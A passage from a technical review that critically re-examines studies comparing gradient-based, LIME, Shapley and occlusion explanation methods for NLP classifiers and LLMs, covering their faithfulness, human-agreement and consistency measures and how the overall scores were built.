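| Tweet sentiment | 2,748 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Movie Reviews appears as "IMDB" in the results tables, but it is the small annotated collection that is also part of ERASER. It is the weakest of the three tests because it has only 199 test reviews, the LSTM did not learn the task well, and BERT's 512-token limit must have excluded part of many reviews.

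Atanasova and colleagues trained each classifier from five random starting points and averaged the scores. They also made five untrained copies of each, with random weights.

The study compared three gradient methods (plain gradients, gradient times input and guided backpropagation) with occlusion, Shapley value sampling and LIME, using random scores as a baseline. It did not include integrated gradients or DeepLIFT.

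The study turned the output of each gradient method into token scores in two ways, with the mean and with the L2 norm. For gradient times input, the mean is the usual dot product divided by the number of dimensions, so both rank words the same way. The L2 norm of the same products can rank words differently, because positive and negative products don't cancel.

### Agreement with people

The measure of agreement was mean average precision. With BERT, gradient times input with the L2 norm scored highest on all three datasets: 0.624 on e-SNLI, 0.193 on Movie Reviews and 0.774 on tweets. Random scores got 0.297, 0.079 and 0.573. The best other methods were occlusion on e-SNLI (0.537), Shapley value sampling on Movie Reviews (0.168) and LIME on tweets (0.745).

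The choice of mean or norm had a larger effect than the choice of method. With the mean, gradient times input fell to 0.356 on e-SNLI, far below occlusion.

Some of this agreement does not depend on what the classifier learned. On Movie Reviews, plain gradients scored 0.108 for the trained LSTM and 0.106 for its untrained copy. On e-SNLI, the untrained LSTM's gradients scored 0.410, compared with 0.297 for random scores. BERT's agreement did depend on training, since its plain gradients on e-SNLI scored 0.255 without training and 0.615 with it.

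### Masking the top-ranked words

To test faithfulness, the study masked increasing shares of each text and measured the area under the F1 curve, where a lower area means a more faithful explanation. Random scores gave areas of 56.1 on e-SNLI, 49.3 on Movie Reviews and 56.5 on tweets.

| Classifier and dataset | All three gradient methods, L2 norm | Plain gradient, mean | Other two gradient methods, mean | LIME | Shapley sampling | Occlusion |
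|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 37.1–38.0 | 38.0 | 53.4–57.0 | 48.1 | 56.1 | 55.2 |
| BERT, Movie Reviews | 49.1–50.2 | 49.3 | 64.5–67.7 | 59.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| BERT, tweets | 37.0–39.3 | 39.2 | 55.5–57.6 | 42.2 | 53.0 | 52.2 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | 31.6–34.2 | 34.3 | 47.1–47.7 | 56.2 | 51.8 | 54.3 |
| CNN, Movie Reviews | 49.0–49.8 | 49.6 | 62.1–67.0 | 59.1 | 59.7 | 59.9 |
| CNN, tweets | 35.6–35.9 | 35.7 | 44.9–64.5 | 65.8 | 64.7 | 61.2 |
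| LSTM, e-SNLI | 38.0–38.3 | 38.3 | 44.5–49.5 | 51.9 | 51.1 | 54.7 |
| LSTM, Movie Reviews | 35.9–36.2 | 36.0 | 43.6–46.0 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 45.0 |
| LSTM, tweets | 36.8–37.2 | 37.2 | 43.7–48.7 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 48.7 |

Gradients with the L2 norm performed best in every row. They beat random scores by a large margin on e-SNLI and tweets, but no method clearly beat random scores on Movie Reviews with BERT and the CNN.

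The LSTM's scores of 36 to 46 on Movie Reviews can't be compared with the random score of 49.3, because Atanasova and colleagues' table gives only one random score per dataset for all three classifiers. The LSTM starts with an F1 of 0.57, so almost any ranking will give it a small area, which can make it seem to do better.

More strangely, several results are much worse than random, although a method that ignored the classifier should match random scores. For BERT on Movie Reviews, occlusion scored 69.0 against 49.3 for random, so masking its top words hurt the classifier less than masking arbitrary ones. Reversed rankings would explain the poor removal scores but not the agreement scores. On tweets with the CNN, LIME's agreement with people was 0.737, well above chance, while its removal score was the worst of all. The paper offers no explanation. Other removal tests have placed occlusion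 and Shapley value sampling at or near the top, so the poor scores here are weak evidence against these methods in general.

### Confidence indication

The first of the three further properties is whether an explanation shows how confident the classifier was. The procedure scores every token for each class, subtracts the scores for the other class from those for the predicted class, and adds up the differences over the text. With three classes, it uses the largest, smallest and average difference. A logistic regression then predicts the classifier's confidence from these sums, and the average error of its predictions is the measure of this property.

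BERT's confidence is nearly always very high, so the regression could do well by always predicting the average. Atanasova and colleagues therefore repeated low-confidence texts in the regression's training data until every band of confidence was equally common.

With BERT on e-SNLI, the average error was 0.136 for LIME, 0.158 for Shapley value sampling, 0.258 for gradient times input with the L2 norm, and 0.276 for random scores. On Movie Reviews, only Shapley value sampling (0.120) had a lower average error than random scores (0.160).

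Shapley values have an advantage here that comes from completeness. Suppose a two-class model gives a review a probability p of being negative and gives a blank text a probability b. If the scores explain these probabilities, the differences between the two classes add up to

sum of differences = 2(p − b)

For p = 0.93 and b = 0.40, the sum is 1.06, and the regression can recover p from it. But the sum would be the same if the method gave all the credit to the word "the". Confidence indication is therefore weak evidence of whether the right words have high scores, and a user who wants to know the confidence can read the probability.

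The L2 norm does badly because it discards the sign, which carries much of the information about the class a word supports. For the CNN on Movie Reviews, gradient times input had an error of 0.071 with the mean, the lowest of any method, and 0.160 with the L2 norm.

### Rationale consistency and dataset consistency

Rationale consistency compares different models on the same text. If two copies of a classifier process a text in similar ways, their explanations should be similar too. For models s and p and text xᵢ, the measure is

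ρ = rank correlation over texts of [distance between activations of s and p on xᵢ, distance between their token scores on xᵢ]

Trained copies supply pairs that should reason alike, and the untrained copies supply pairs that should not.

Dataset consistency is the same comparison between two texts on one model. Texts that produce similar activations should have similar explanations. The study used 4,000 pairs of texts per dataset, half chosen for high word overlap and half at random.

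| Method | Rationale consistency on e-SNLI: BERT | CNN | LSTM | Dataset consistency on e-SNLI: BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Gradient times input, mean | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| LIME | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
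| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.36 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

No method leads throughout the comparison. For the LSTM, occlusion has the best rationale consistency only on Movie Reviews, while LIME is slightly ahead on e-SNLI and plain gradients lead on tweets. These results come from the table by Atanasova and colleagues, who nonetheless write that occlusion is best for the LSTM on all tasks.

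Both measures depend on the assumption that similar activations mean similar reasoning. But two networks can perform the same computation with their internal units in a different order. Their explanations would be identical, while their activations would be far apart when compared unit by unit. Averaging the activations before comparing them avoids this problem but reduces each network to very few numbers. The paper's description is consistent with both unit-by-unit comparison and comparison of averages.

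The problem is probably smaller for BERT, because all its trained copies start from the same pre-trained weights. Word position also affects dataset consistency if the measure subtracts scores position by position, as the formula suggests. Equivalent explanations of "The plot is dreadful" and "A dreadful plot" would then look different, because "dreadful" is in a different position in each.

Some results suggest that the measures respond to something other than the explanations. On Movie Reviews with the CNN, random scores had a rationale consistency of 0.43 when they should have had none, possibly because of differences in text length. On the same dataset, the dataset consistency of plain gradients was 0.43 with the CNN and −0.17 with the LSTM, while that of occlusion was −0.36 with the CNN and 0.43 with the LSTM.

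In *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, Atanasova (2022) went on to use faithfulness, dataset consistency and confidence indication as extra training signals for models that produce explanations. Faults in the measures matter more when they are used for training, because a model can learn to exploit them.

### Computing cost

In every setting, the three gradient methods needed about the same amount of computation as each other and less than LIME, Shapley value sampling and occlusion. On Movie Reviews, the other methods needed from about 80 times as much computation as a plain gradient (occlusion with the CNN) to almost 100,000 times as much (LIME with the LSTM). The figures for LIME vary oddly on short texts. With BERT, it needed 4 times as much computation as a plain gradient on e-SNLI pairs but about 570 times as much on tweets, which are slightly shorter.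 On e-SNLI it even needed less than occlusion, which takes only about one run per token, so LIME must have used very few samples there or the count missed some of its runs.

### How the overall score combines the results

The main ranking uses one overall score per method. For each classifier and dataset, the score is the average of the measures, each rescaled so that the worst of the ten rows gets 0 and the best gets 1, as in the UNIREX comparison. The table gives the scores for BERT.

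| Method | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.772 | 0.671 | 0.707 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.468 | 0.236 | 0.287 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 norm | 0.782 | 0.676 | 0.685 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
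| Shapley sampling | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

On Movie Reviews, random scores rank above both Shapley value sampling and occlusion overall. The paper describes the overall score as the mean of all the properties, but the detailed results reproduce it only if the amount of computation counts as a sixth measure. Random scores need almost no computation and get 1 on this measure, while Shapley value sampling needs the most and gets 0. Without this measure, Shapley value sampling averages 0.58 and random scores average 0.42, but occlusion is still below random scores.

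LIME has the highest overall score in two of the nine combinations of classifier and dataset: BERT on e-SNLI and the CNN on tweets.

| Measure (CNN, tweets) | LIME | Rescaled | Gradient times input, L2 norm | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 0.737 | 0.75 | 0.774 | 0.87 |
| Removal area (lower is better) | 65.8 | 0.00 | 35.9 | 0.99 |
| Confidence error (lower is better) | 0.202 | 0.46 | 0.248 | 0.10 |
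| Rationale consistency | 0.730 | 1.00 | 0.495 | 0.68 |
| Dataset consistency | 0.023 | 0.87 | −0.076 | 0.18 |
| Computing cost (as reported) | 15,200 | 1.00 | 4,120 | 1.00 |
| Overall score | | 0.681 | | 0.636 |

LIME ranks first overall even though its removal score is the worst of all ten rows, including the one for random scores. It ranks first because of dataset consistency, where every method's correlation was between −0.10 and 0.04. Rescaling stretches these tiny differences to the full range from 0 to 1, so they count as much as a 30-point gap in the removal test. Without dataset consistency, gradient times input would lead by 0.73 to 0.64.

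Changing the weights can also hurt the gradient methods. Speed makes up a sixth of the score, but someone who explains a few decisions a day has little reason to weight it that heavily. On the other five measures, Shapley value sampling comes first for the CNN on tweets with 0.76, and the best gradient version gets 0.56. For BERT on tweets, leaving out speed shrinks the lead of gradient times input over Shapley value sampling from 0.09 to 0.01.

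Rescaling within each combination also means that the overall scores can't be compared between classifiers. A score of 0.88 for the CNN and 0.80 for BERT only shows how a method compared with the others on each classifier. Atanasova and colleagues nevertheless note that the scores are highest for the CNN on two datasets, and suggest that explanation methods may work less well on large, complex networks.

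### Why the mean spoils two methods and spares the third

For BERT, switching from the mean to the L2 norm raised the overall score of gradient times input by 0.43 on e-SNLI, 0.24 on Movie Reviews and 0.45 on tweets. The gap between the best gradient version and the best other method was much smaller. The gradient version was 0.01 behind on e-SNLI, 0.08 ahead on Movie Reviews and 0.09 ahead on tweets.

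Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean does badly because averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words. But this doesn't explain why the mean hardly affects plain gradients, which have just as many values. The small effect on plain gradients also seems to contradict Bastings and colleagues' test with planted words, in which averaging ruined plain gradients on BERT.

The likely explanation is that the study used absolute values for its plain gradients. The paper's names for these methods match those in Captum, a software library that returns absolute values for plain gradients by default. Positive and negative gradients can't cancel when their absolute values are averaged, and the result is the L1 norm divided by the number of dimensions.

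On BERT, which has no ReLUs in its main layers, guided backpropagation should return the plain gradient. With the L2 norm, the two methods do score the same on e-SNLI, at 0.615 for agreement and 38.01 for removal. With the mean, agreement is 0.614 for plain gradients and 0.340 for guided backpropagation. The same gradients can give both results if only the plain version is made positive before averaging. This is an inference from the scores, and it could be confirmed in the code released by CopeNLU, the research group behind the study.

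The two methods also have identical agreement and removal scores for the CNN on e-SNLI with the L2 norm, even though that network uses a ReLU. The modified backward pass apparently had no effect there either, so in practice the study tested two gradient methods instead of three.

### Whether gradients are what won

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations are the best for all three models and all three tasks, and that the alternatives are slower and considerably less faithful. A gradient-based method has the highest overall score in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and the second highest in the other two. Gradient times input with the L2 norm alone beats LIME, Shapley value sampling and occlusion in the same seven combinations, so the result is not due to gradient-based methods having more chances to win with six of the nine entries.

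However, if the plain gradients were absolute values, four of the six gradient versions ignore the sign, and these four had better removal scores than all the other versions in all nine combinations. The two gradient versions that keep the sign did about as badly as LIME, Shapley value sampling and occlusion, which also keep it. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of using gradients from the benefit of ignoring the sign. Ranking the words by the absolute value of their LIME, Shapley and occlusion scores would have separated the two, but the paper reports no such test.

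The results thus support only some gradient-based methods. For short texts, they support ranking words by the norm of the gradient or of gradient times input. They count against the standard signed version of gradient times input. They provide no evidence about integrated gradients, whose scores keep their sign when summed in the usual way.

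## Whether the result holds for other data, newer encoders and large language models

The 2020 comparison favoured ranking words by gradient norms on short texts. Its only transformer was BERT, and it left out integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Later studies include both methods, newer encoders and large language models, but they also use different texts, measures and settings. Any of these differences could change which method ranks best, and only comparisons that vary one at a time can show which difference is responsible.

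### Shapley values and attention on BERT

In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (2025), Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke explained three BERT classifiers, one each for film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDb) and news topics (AG News). They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency with mask tokens, at cutoffs of 10%, 20% and 50%.

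| Method | SST-2, compr. | SST-2, suff. | IMDb, compr. | IMDb, suff. | AG News, compr. | AG News, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 | 0.160 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, classification token | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.170 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all tokens (Grad-SAM) | 0.152 | 0.191 | 0.115 | 0.229 | 0.086 | 0.201 |
| Attention alone, classification token | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.208 |
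| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |

SHAP has the best score in four of the six columns, though on SST-2 its scores and those of the best gradient version are within each other's margins of error. SHAP also ranks first on all three datasets by a third measure, how often the top 20% of tokens alone reproduce the original prediction. These figures can't be compared with those of other studies. As printed, the comprehensiveness formula adds three drops and divides by five, so no method could score above 0.6.

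None of the gradient methods in the table is a plain gradient. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class logit with respect to that weight, set negative gradients to zero, and average over all layers and heads:

sᵢ = average over layers and heads of [attention to token i × max(0, ∂logit / ∂attention)]

Eggen and colleagues present the best version as a Shapley value. But they define the value of a set of tokens as the sum of the tokens' individual terms, so each token's Shapley value is its own term, as they acknowledge. The method therefore takes one forward and one backward pass, far fewer than SHAP needs.

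The way token scores are computed from attention matters more here than the choice between SHAP and gradients. Grad-SAM adds up the attention that a token receives from all tokens. Counting only the attention from BERT's classification token works better, and on IMDb it raised comprehensiveness from 0.115 to 0.236.

The 2020 comparison didn't settle why Shapley value sampling, which kept the signs of its scores, did badly in the removal test. Eggen and colleagues ranked tokens by absolute value, and SHAP did well. This fits the suspicion that the earlier method did badly because of its signed scores, not its lack of gradients. It doesn't prove it, because the two studies used different removal tests and only the first included plain gradients.

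Sampling may also cause differences. On sentences of at most 15 tokens, for which exact Shapley values are feasible to compute, those values scored 0.215 for comprehensiveness and SHAP scored 0.216. On long reviews, the sampling method can change the score a lot. One attention-based variant scored 0.120 on IMDb with 100 subsets drawn using KernelSHAP's probabilities, but 0.059 with 100 subsets drawn at random, close to the 0.039 of random scores.

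The methods ranked differently again on a newer encoder. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, using the Movie Reviews dataset. DeepLIFT had the best faithfulness scores overall, and its lead was clearest on the soft removal measures. SHAP agreed best with human annotations, whereas in 2020, on annotated reviews from the same collection, gradient times input with the L2 norm had agreed best. Integrated gradients concentrated its scores on the fewest words.

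### Texts about women and texts about men

An average over a dataset can hide differences between groups of texts. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations for texts about women with those for texts about men. They tested plain gradients, gradient times input, LIME, SHAP, and integrated gradients with and without an extra multiplication by the input. The models were TinyBERT, BERT, RoBERTa-large, FairBERTa (a version trained to treat genders more evenly) and GPT-2.

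They used three sources of text:

- **GECO** contains 1,610 pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". The classifier labels the gender of the whole sentence or, in a second version, of its subject.
- **Stereotypes** contains 1,675 pairs written by a language model. The classifier decides whether a sentence expresses a common stereotype.
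- **COMPAS** turns records of defendants into short texts, and the classifier predicts whether they will reoffend.

Seven measures covered faithfulness, how concentrated the explanation scores were, and how stable they were under small changes to the input. With five training runs per model, there were 5,040 comparisons. The results for the two genders differed significantly in 72.4% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance if there were no differences. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations. For example, if comprehensiveness has a standard deviation of 0.2, that is a difference of at least 0.04, such as between averages of 0.40 and 0.44.

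| Method | Comparisons with a significant difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 49% |
| Gradient times input | 51.1% |
| Plain gradient | 51.3% |
| LIME | 57% |
| SHAP | 59% |
| Integrated gradients times input | 60% |

Gradient methods have a slight advantage in this table, but one extra multiplication moves integrated gradients from the lowest rate to the highest.

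Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the differences. When they trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO alone, where the two genders are perfectly balanced, more than 80% of comparisons still showed a significant difference.

However, a classifier can treat the genders differently even when the data is balanced. Suppose a classifier gives "female" a probability of 0.95 when a sentence contains "she", and gives "male" a probability of 0.95 otherwise. Masking "she" lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.95 to 0.05, so comprehensiveness is 0.90. Masking "he" or any other word in a male sentence changes nothing, so no explanation of that sentence can score above 0. The scores then differ by gender even if every explanation is exact. In the study, the different methods mostly favoured the same gender on the faithfulness measures for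 a given model, which suggests such an effect.

The concentration of the scores gives better evidence against particular methods. With RoBERTa on GECO, LIME and SHAP concentrated their scores to different degrees for the two genders in all five runs, while plain gradients and integrated gradients did so in none. The classifiers were the same, so the difference must come from the methods.

The results also depended on the measure. On Stereotypes, ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency differed by gender in 71.5% of runs, but the soft versions did so in fewer than 20%. The soft versions may avoid a distortion, or they may be less sensitive to real differences, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In COMPAS, the male and female defendants are different people with different records, so something other than gender may explain the difference in their scores.

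### When the label is a word

A decoder such as Llama produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To classify a review, a user asks for a one-word answer, such as "Positive" or "Negative", and takes the more likely word. An explanation method can then start from that word's logit at the position where the answer begins. One backward pass still gives a gradient for every input token.

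The input to a prompted large language model also includes instructions. The sentiment prompt in *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) includes an instruction to respond only with "Positive" or "Negative". Changing those words would strongly affect the answer, so they can receive high scores even though they contain no information about the film. A rationale should therefore rank only the words of the review, and a removal test should leave the instructions intact.

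The choice of output also matters more, because an input word can make both label words more likely than all other replies. Subtracting the logit for "Positive" from the logit for "Negative" removes this effect. Damaged inputs can also make a decoder stop answering with a label. Huang and Chan ended the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, to keep Llama to the required format.

In a decoder, the first few tokens often receive a lot of attention regardless of their content, an effect called an attention sink. *Jacobian Scopes* attributes high scores for early tokens to this effect in one example, where Llama continued a random series of numbers. Users who see high scores at the start of a prompt can run unrelated texts through the same template. If the start always scores high, those scores probably reflect position rather than content.

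*Jacobian Scopes* also tests the version of gradients that did well in 2020, the L2 norm of the gradient of the target word's logit, which it calls "Semantic Scope". The tasks are predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and translating from German to English. Neither is classification, but each explanation still concerns one output word. The test replaces the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measures the drop in the log-probability of the correct word. The table shows the size of this drop, so higher is better.

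| Model | LAMBADA: integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Gradient, L2 norm | Translation: integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Gradient, L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
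| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 0.87 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.06 |

All three methods clearly beat random removal, which scored between 0.18 and 0.42. The L2 norm was the best of the three in all four Llama settings and the worst in all four Qwen settings. The data, the measure and the method settings were the same, so the difference comes from the models. Integrated gradients was far behind on Llama-3.2 3B but did best on translation with Gemma-3 4B. *Jacobian Scopes* suggests the way Gemma alternates between local and global attention may matter, but does not test this.

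Two other versions of the gradient did slightly better in most settings. They measure how a token affects the whole distribution over next words or the model's confidence, without specifying a target word. For a classifier, they could help find influential words, but they can't show which label a word supports. The comparison doesn't include methods that score words by removing them, such as LIME, occlusion or Shapley values, so it can't show whether gradients beat them on decoders.

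### How random scores beat gradients

Huang and Chan tested gradient methods on decoders that classify text. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on IMDb, SST-2, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and two text-generation tasks. They started from a version of the soft removal measures that Zhao and Shan (2024) had adapted to language models.

This version treats a token's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as its chance of survival. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise a zero vector replaces it. The measure then compares the model's probabilities for the next word before and after, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

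soft sufficiency = max(0, D(blank) − D(kept)) / D(blank)

D(kept) is the distance after the random removal, and D(blank) is the distance when every embedding is zero. If D(blank) is 0.8 and D(kept) is 0.6, soft sufficiency is 0.25. A higher score is better, the reverse of the original sign convention. Zhao and Aletras blanked out part of each token, but the formula as written removes whole tokens, so it loses much of the protection against unnatural inputs that motivated the soft measures.

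Like the original soft measures, it favours methods whose scores keep more of the text. The table shows its uncorrected results for Llama on IMDb.

| Method | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) | Expected number of words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 62 |
| Random scores | 0.132 | 80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 18 |
| Plain gradient | 0.087 | 21 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.087 | 20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.086 | 19 |
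| Attention, last layer | 0.052 | 17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.032 | 8 |

Random scores beat every established method, but they also kept about four times as many words as the gradient methods did. Huang and Chan therefore raise all the scores for a text to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) × (s₁^α + … + sₘ^α) = π

Suppose four tokens score 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, so that 1.11 of them are kept on average. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which keeps 1.7 tokens on average and leaves the ranking unchanged. The test is repeated with π from 0.05 to 0.95, with three random removals for each value, and the area under the resulting curve is reported.

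The correction equalizes the amount of text, but the measure still depends on how the scores are distributed. If one token scores 1 and all the others score 0.001, reaching an average near 0.5 requires an α of about 0.1. Each of the others is then kept about half the time, and any small differences between their scores would barely change how often. A method with more evenly spread scores keeps more of its ranking at the same π.

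| Method (corrected soft sufficiency) | Llama, IMDb | Llama, SST-2 | Llama, BoolQ | Mistral, IMDb | Mistral, SST-2 | Mistral, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.572 | 0.563 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.316 |
| Random scores | 0.557 | 0.549 | 0.334 | 0.293 | 0.337 | 0.299 |
| Plain gradient | 0.420 | 0.503 | 0.324 | 0.402 | 0.413 | 0.294 |
| Gradient times input | 0.384 | 0.493 | 0.317 | 0.431 | 0.297 | 0.292 |
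| Integrated gradients | 0.412 | 0.526 | 0.266 | 0.362 | 0.357 | 0.268 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.401 | 0.493 | 0.326 | 0.432 | 0.300 | 0.289 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.526 | 0.361 | 0.121 | 0.425 | 0.304 | 0.236 |
| Value zeroing | 0.398 | 0.325 | 0.116 | 0.369 | 0.249 | 0.158 |

After the correction, random scores still beat all four standard gradient methods on all three datasets with Llama. With Mistral, the gradient methods clearly beat random scores on IMDb, and plain gradients also beat them on SST-2. On corrected soft comprehensiveness, random scores beat the same four methods on every classification dataset with both models.

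Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral relies less on a few key tokens because of how its attention works, so random removal disrupts it more. This doesn't explain why random scores also did well on Llama. They also write that random scores perform poorly on the corrected measures, but their main results contradict this.

### What Grad-ELLM adds

Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention. In each layer, it takes the vector that each token contributes through attention, multiplies it by the gradient of the label word's logit with respect to the attention output, and weights the result by how strongly the answer position attends to the token. It then sets negative totals to zero and combines the layers. Ordinary attention weights concentrate on a few tokens, so the method replaces them with the underlying similarities, rescaled from 0 to 1, to spread the scores over more words.

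In one negative review, Grad-ELLM highlighted the phrase "very little positive", while attention highlighted only "positive". Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds to explain a long review on Llama, compared with 0.63 seconds for a plain gradient, 6.45 for integrated gradients and 45.2 for value zeroing.

Averaged over all five datasets, it had the highest corrected soft sufficiency on both models. It also had the highest corrected soft comprehensiveness with Llama, at 1.115 compared with 1.078 for random scores, but with Mistral it scored 0.491, below the 0.548 for random scores. The Llama averages deserve little weight because scores on BoolQ reach 2.46 while those on the sentiment datasets stay below 0.5, so a few large values determine the average. A score above 1 means that removing part of the text changed the output more than blanking all of it.

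The comparison also favours Grad-ELLM because of how Huang and Chan chose its number of layers. They report in an appendix that they tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers, using the same measures as in the main experiments, and kept the best setting for each dataset and model. They describe no such search for the rival methods. Grad-ELLM's lead of 0.015 over random scores on IMDb could easily come from that choice.

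### Same model, different test

Other tests of these methods in the same study help to show why random scores did so well. An insertion test starts from an emptied text and restores all the words in ranked order, 5% at a time. It measures how often the label still differs from the original at each step, and the result is the area under the curve. The test uses only the ranking of the words, so the size of the methods' scores can't affect it. The table compares the insertion test with corrected soft sufficiency for Llama, and also includes a variant of the soft test that stores the attention weights from the full text and reuses them after the removal.

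| Method | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) | Soft sufficiency, attention held fixed (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.379 | 0.482 | 0.213 |
| Plain gradient | 0.339 | 0.575 | 0.152 |
| Gradient times input | 0.329 | 0.582 | 0.144 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.331 | 0.571 | 0.153 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.339 | 0.584 | 0.142 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 0.566 | 0.175 |

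The soft scores are averages over five datasets, and the insertion scores are averages over the three classification datasets. On insertion, the gradient methods beat Grad-ELLM and, by a wide margin, random scores. They also beat both on the soft test when attention is held fixed. Most of the lead that random scores have when attention can change therefore seems to come from how Llama redistributes its attention when embeddings are removed. But holding attention fixed ignores any influence a word has by directing attention to other words.

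The result also changed with a larger model. On Llama-3.1-70B, with attention free to change, plain gradients averaged 0.603 on corrected soft sufficiency, compared with 0.510 for random scores. Attention came first with 0.619, and Grad-ELLM fell to fifth with 0.593. The 8-billion-parameter results therefore don't show that gradients fail on decoders in general.

A method can rank very differently on different measures. With Llama, value zeroing had the lowest corrected soft sufficiency of all the methods but the best average in a deletion test, which removes the top-ranked words first and records how often the label changes.

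Which method does better depends on the task, even when the model and the measure stay the same. With both Llama and Mistral, last-layer attention beat all the standard gradient methods in the deletion test on both sentiment datasets, but the gradient methods beat attention on BoolQ. This might be because sentiment often depends on a few strong words, while BoolQ requires matching a question with a passage.

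A single setting can have a similar effect. In the deletion test on IMDb with Llama, Grad-ELLM scored 0.252 with ordinary attention weights and 0.215 with rescaled similarities (higher is better). Rescaling helps it on the soft measures, which reward well-spread scores, but made its ranking of the words worse.

### Rationales that a language model picks when asked

Users can also ask a language model which words decided its answer. This requires no gradients, so it works through an interface that returns only text. But the model generates the list as new text, and it may choose words that would usually justify the label. Such a list could agree well with human marks and still leave out the word that mattered. In the stick example, a model that had relied on "away" might well list "holds a stick" and "empty-handed", because people give such reasons.

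Agreement with people is therefore especially weak evidence of faithfulness for these rationales. Removal tests also apply to them. A fair test removes the listed words, repeats the question, and compares the change in the model's output with the changes from removing the same number of words ranked highest by a gradient method and the same number of random words. The numbers have to match because the model determines how many words it lists.

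Huang and Chan cite *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) for the argument that poor task performance can confound faithfulness tests on instruction-tuned models. If a model answers "true" to almost every yes-or-no question, removing any words from the passage will rarely change the answer, so rationales from prompts, gradients and random choice will all look equally unfaithful. Before comparing rationales, a user should check that the model's answers depend on the text.
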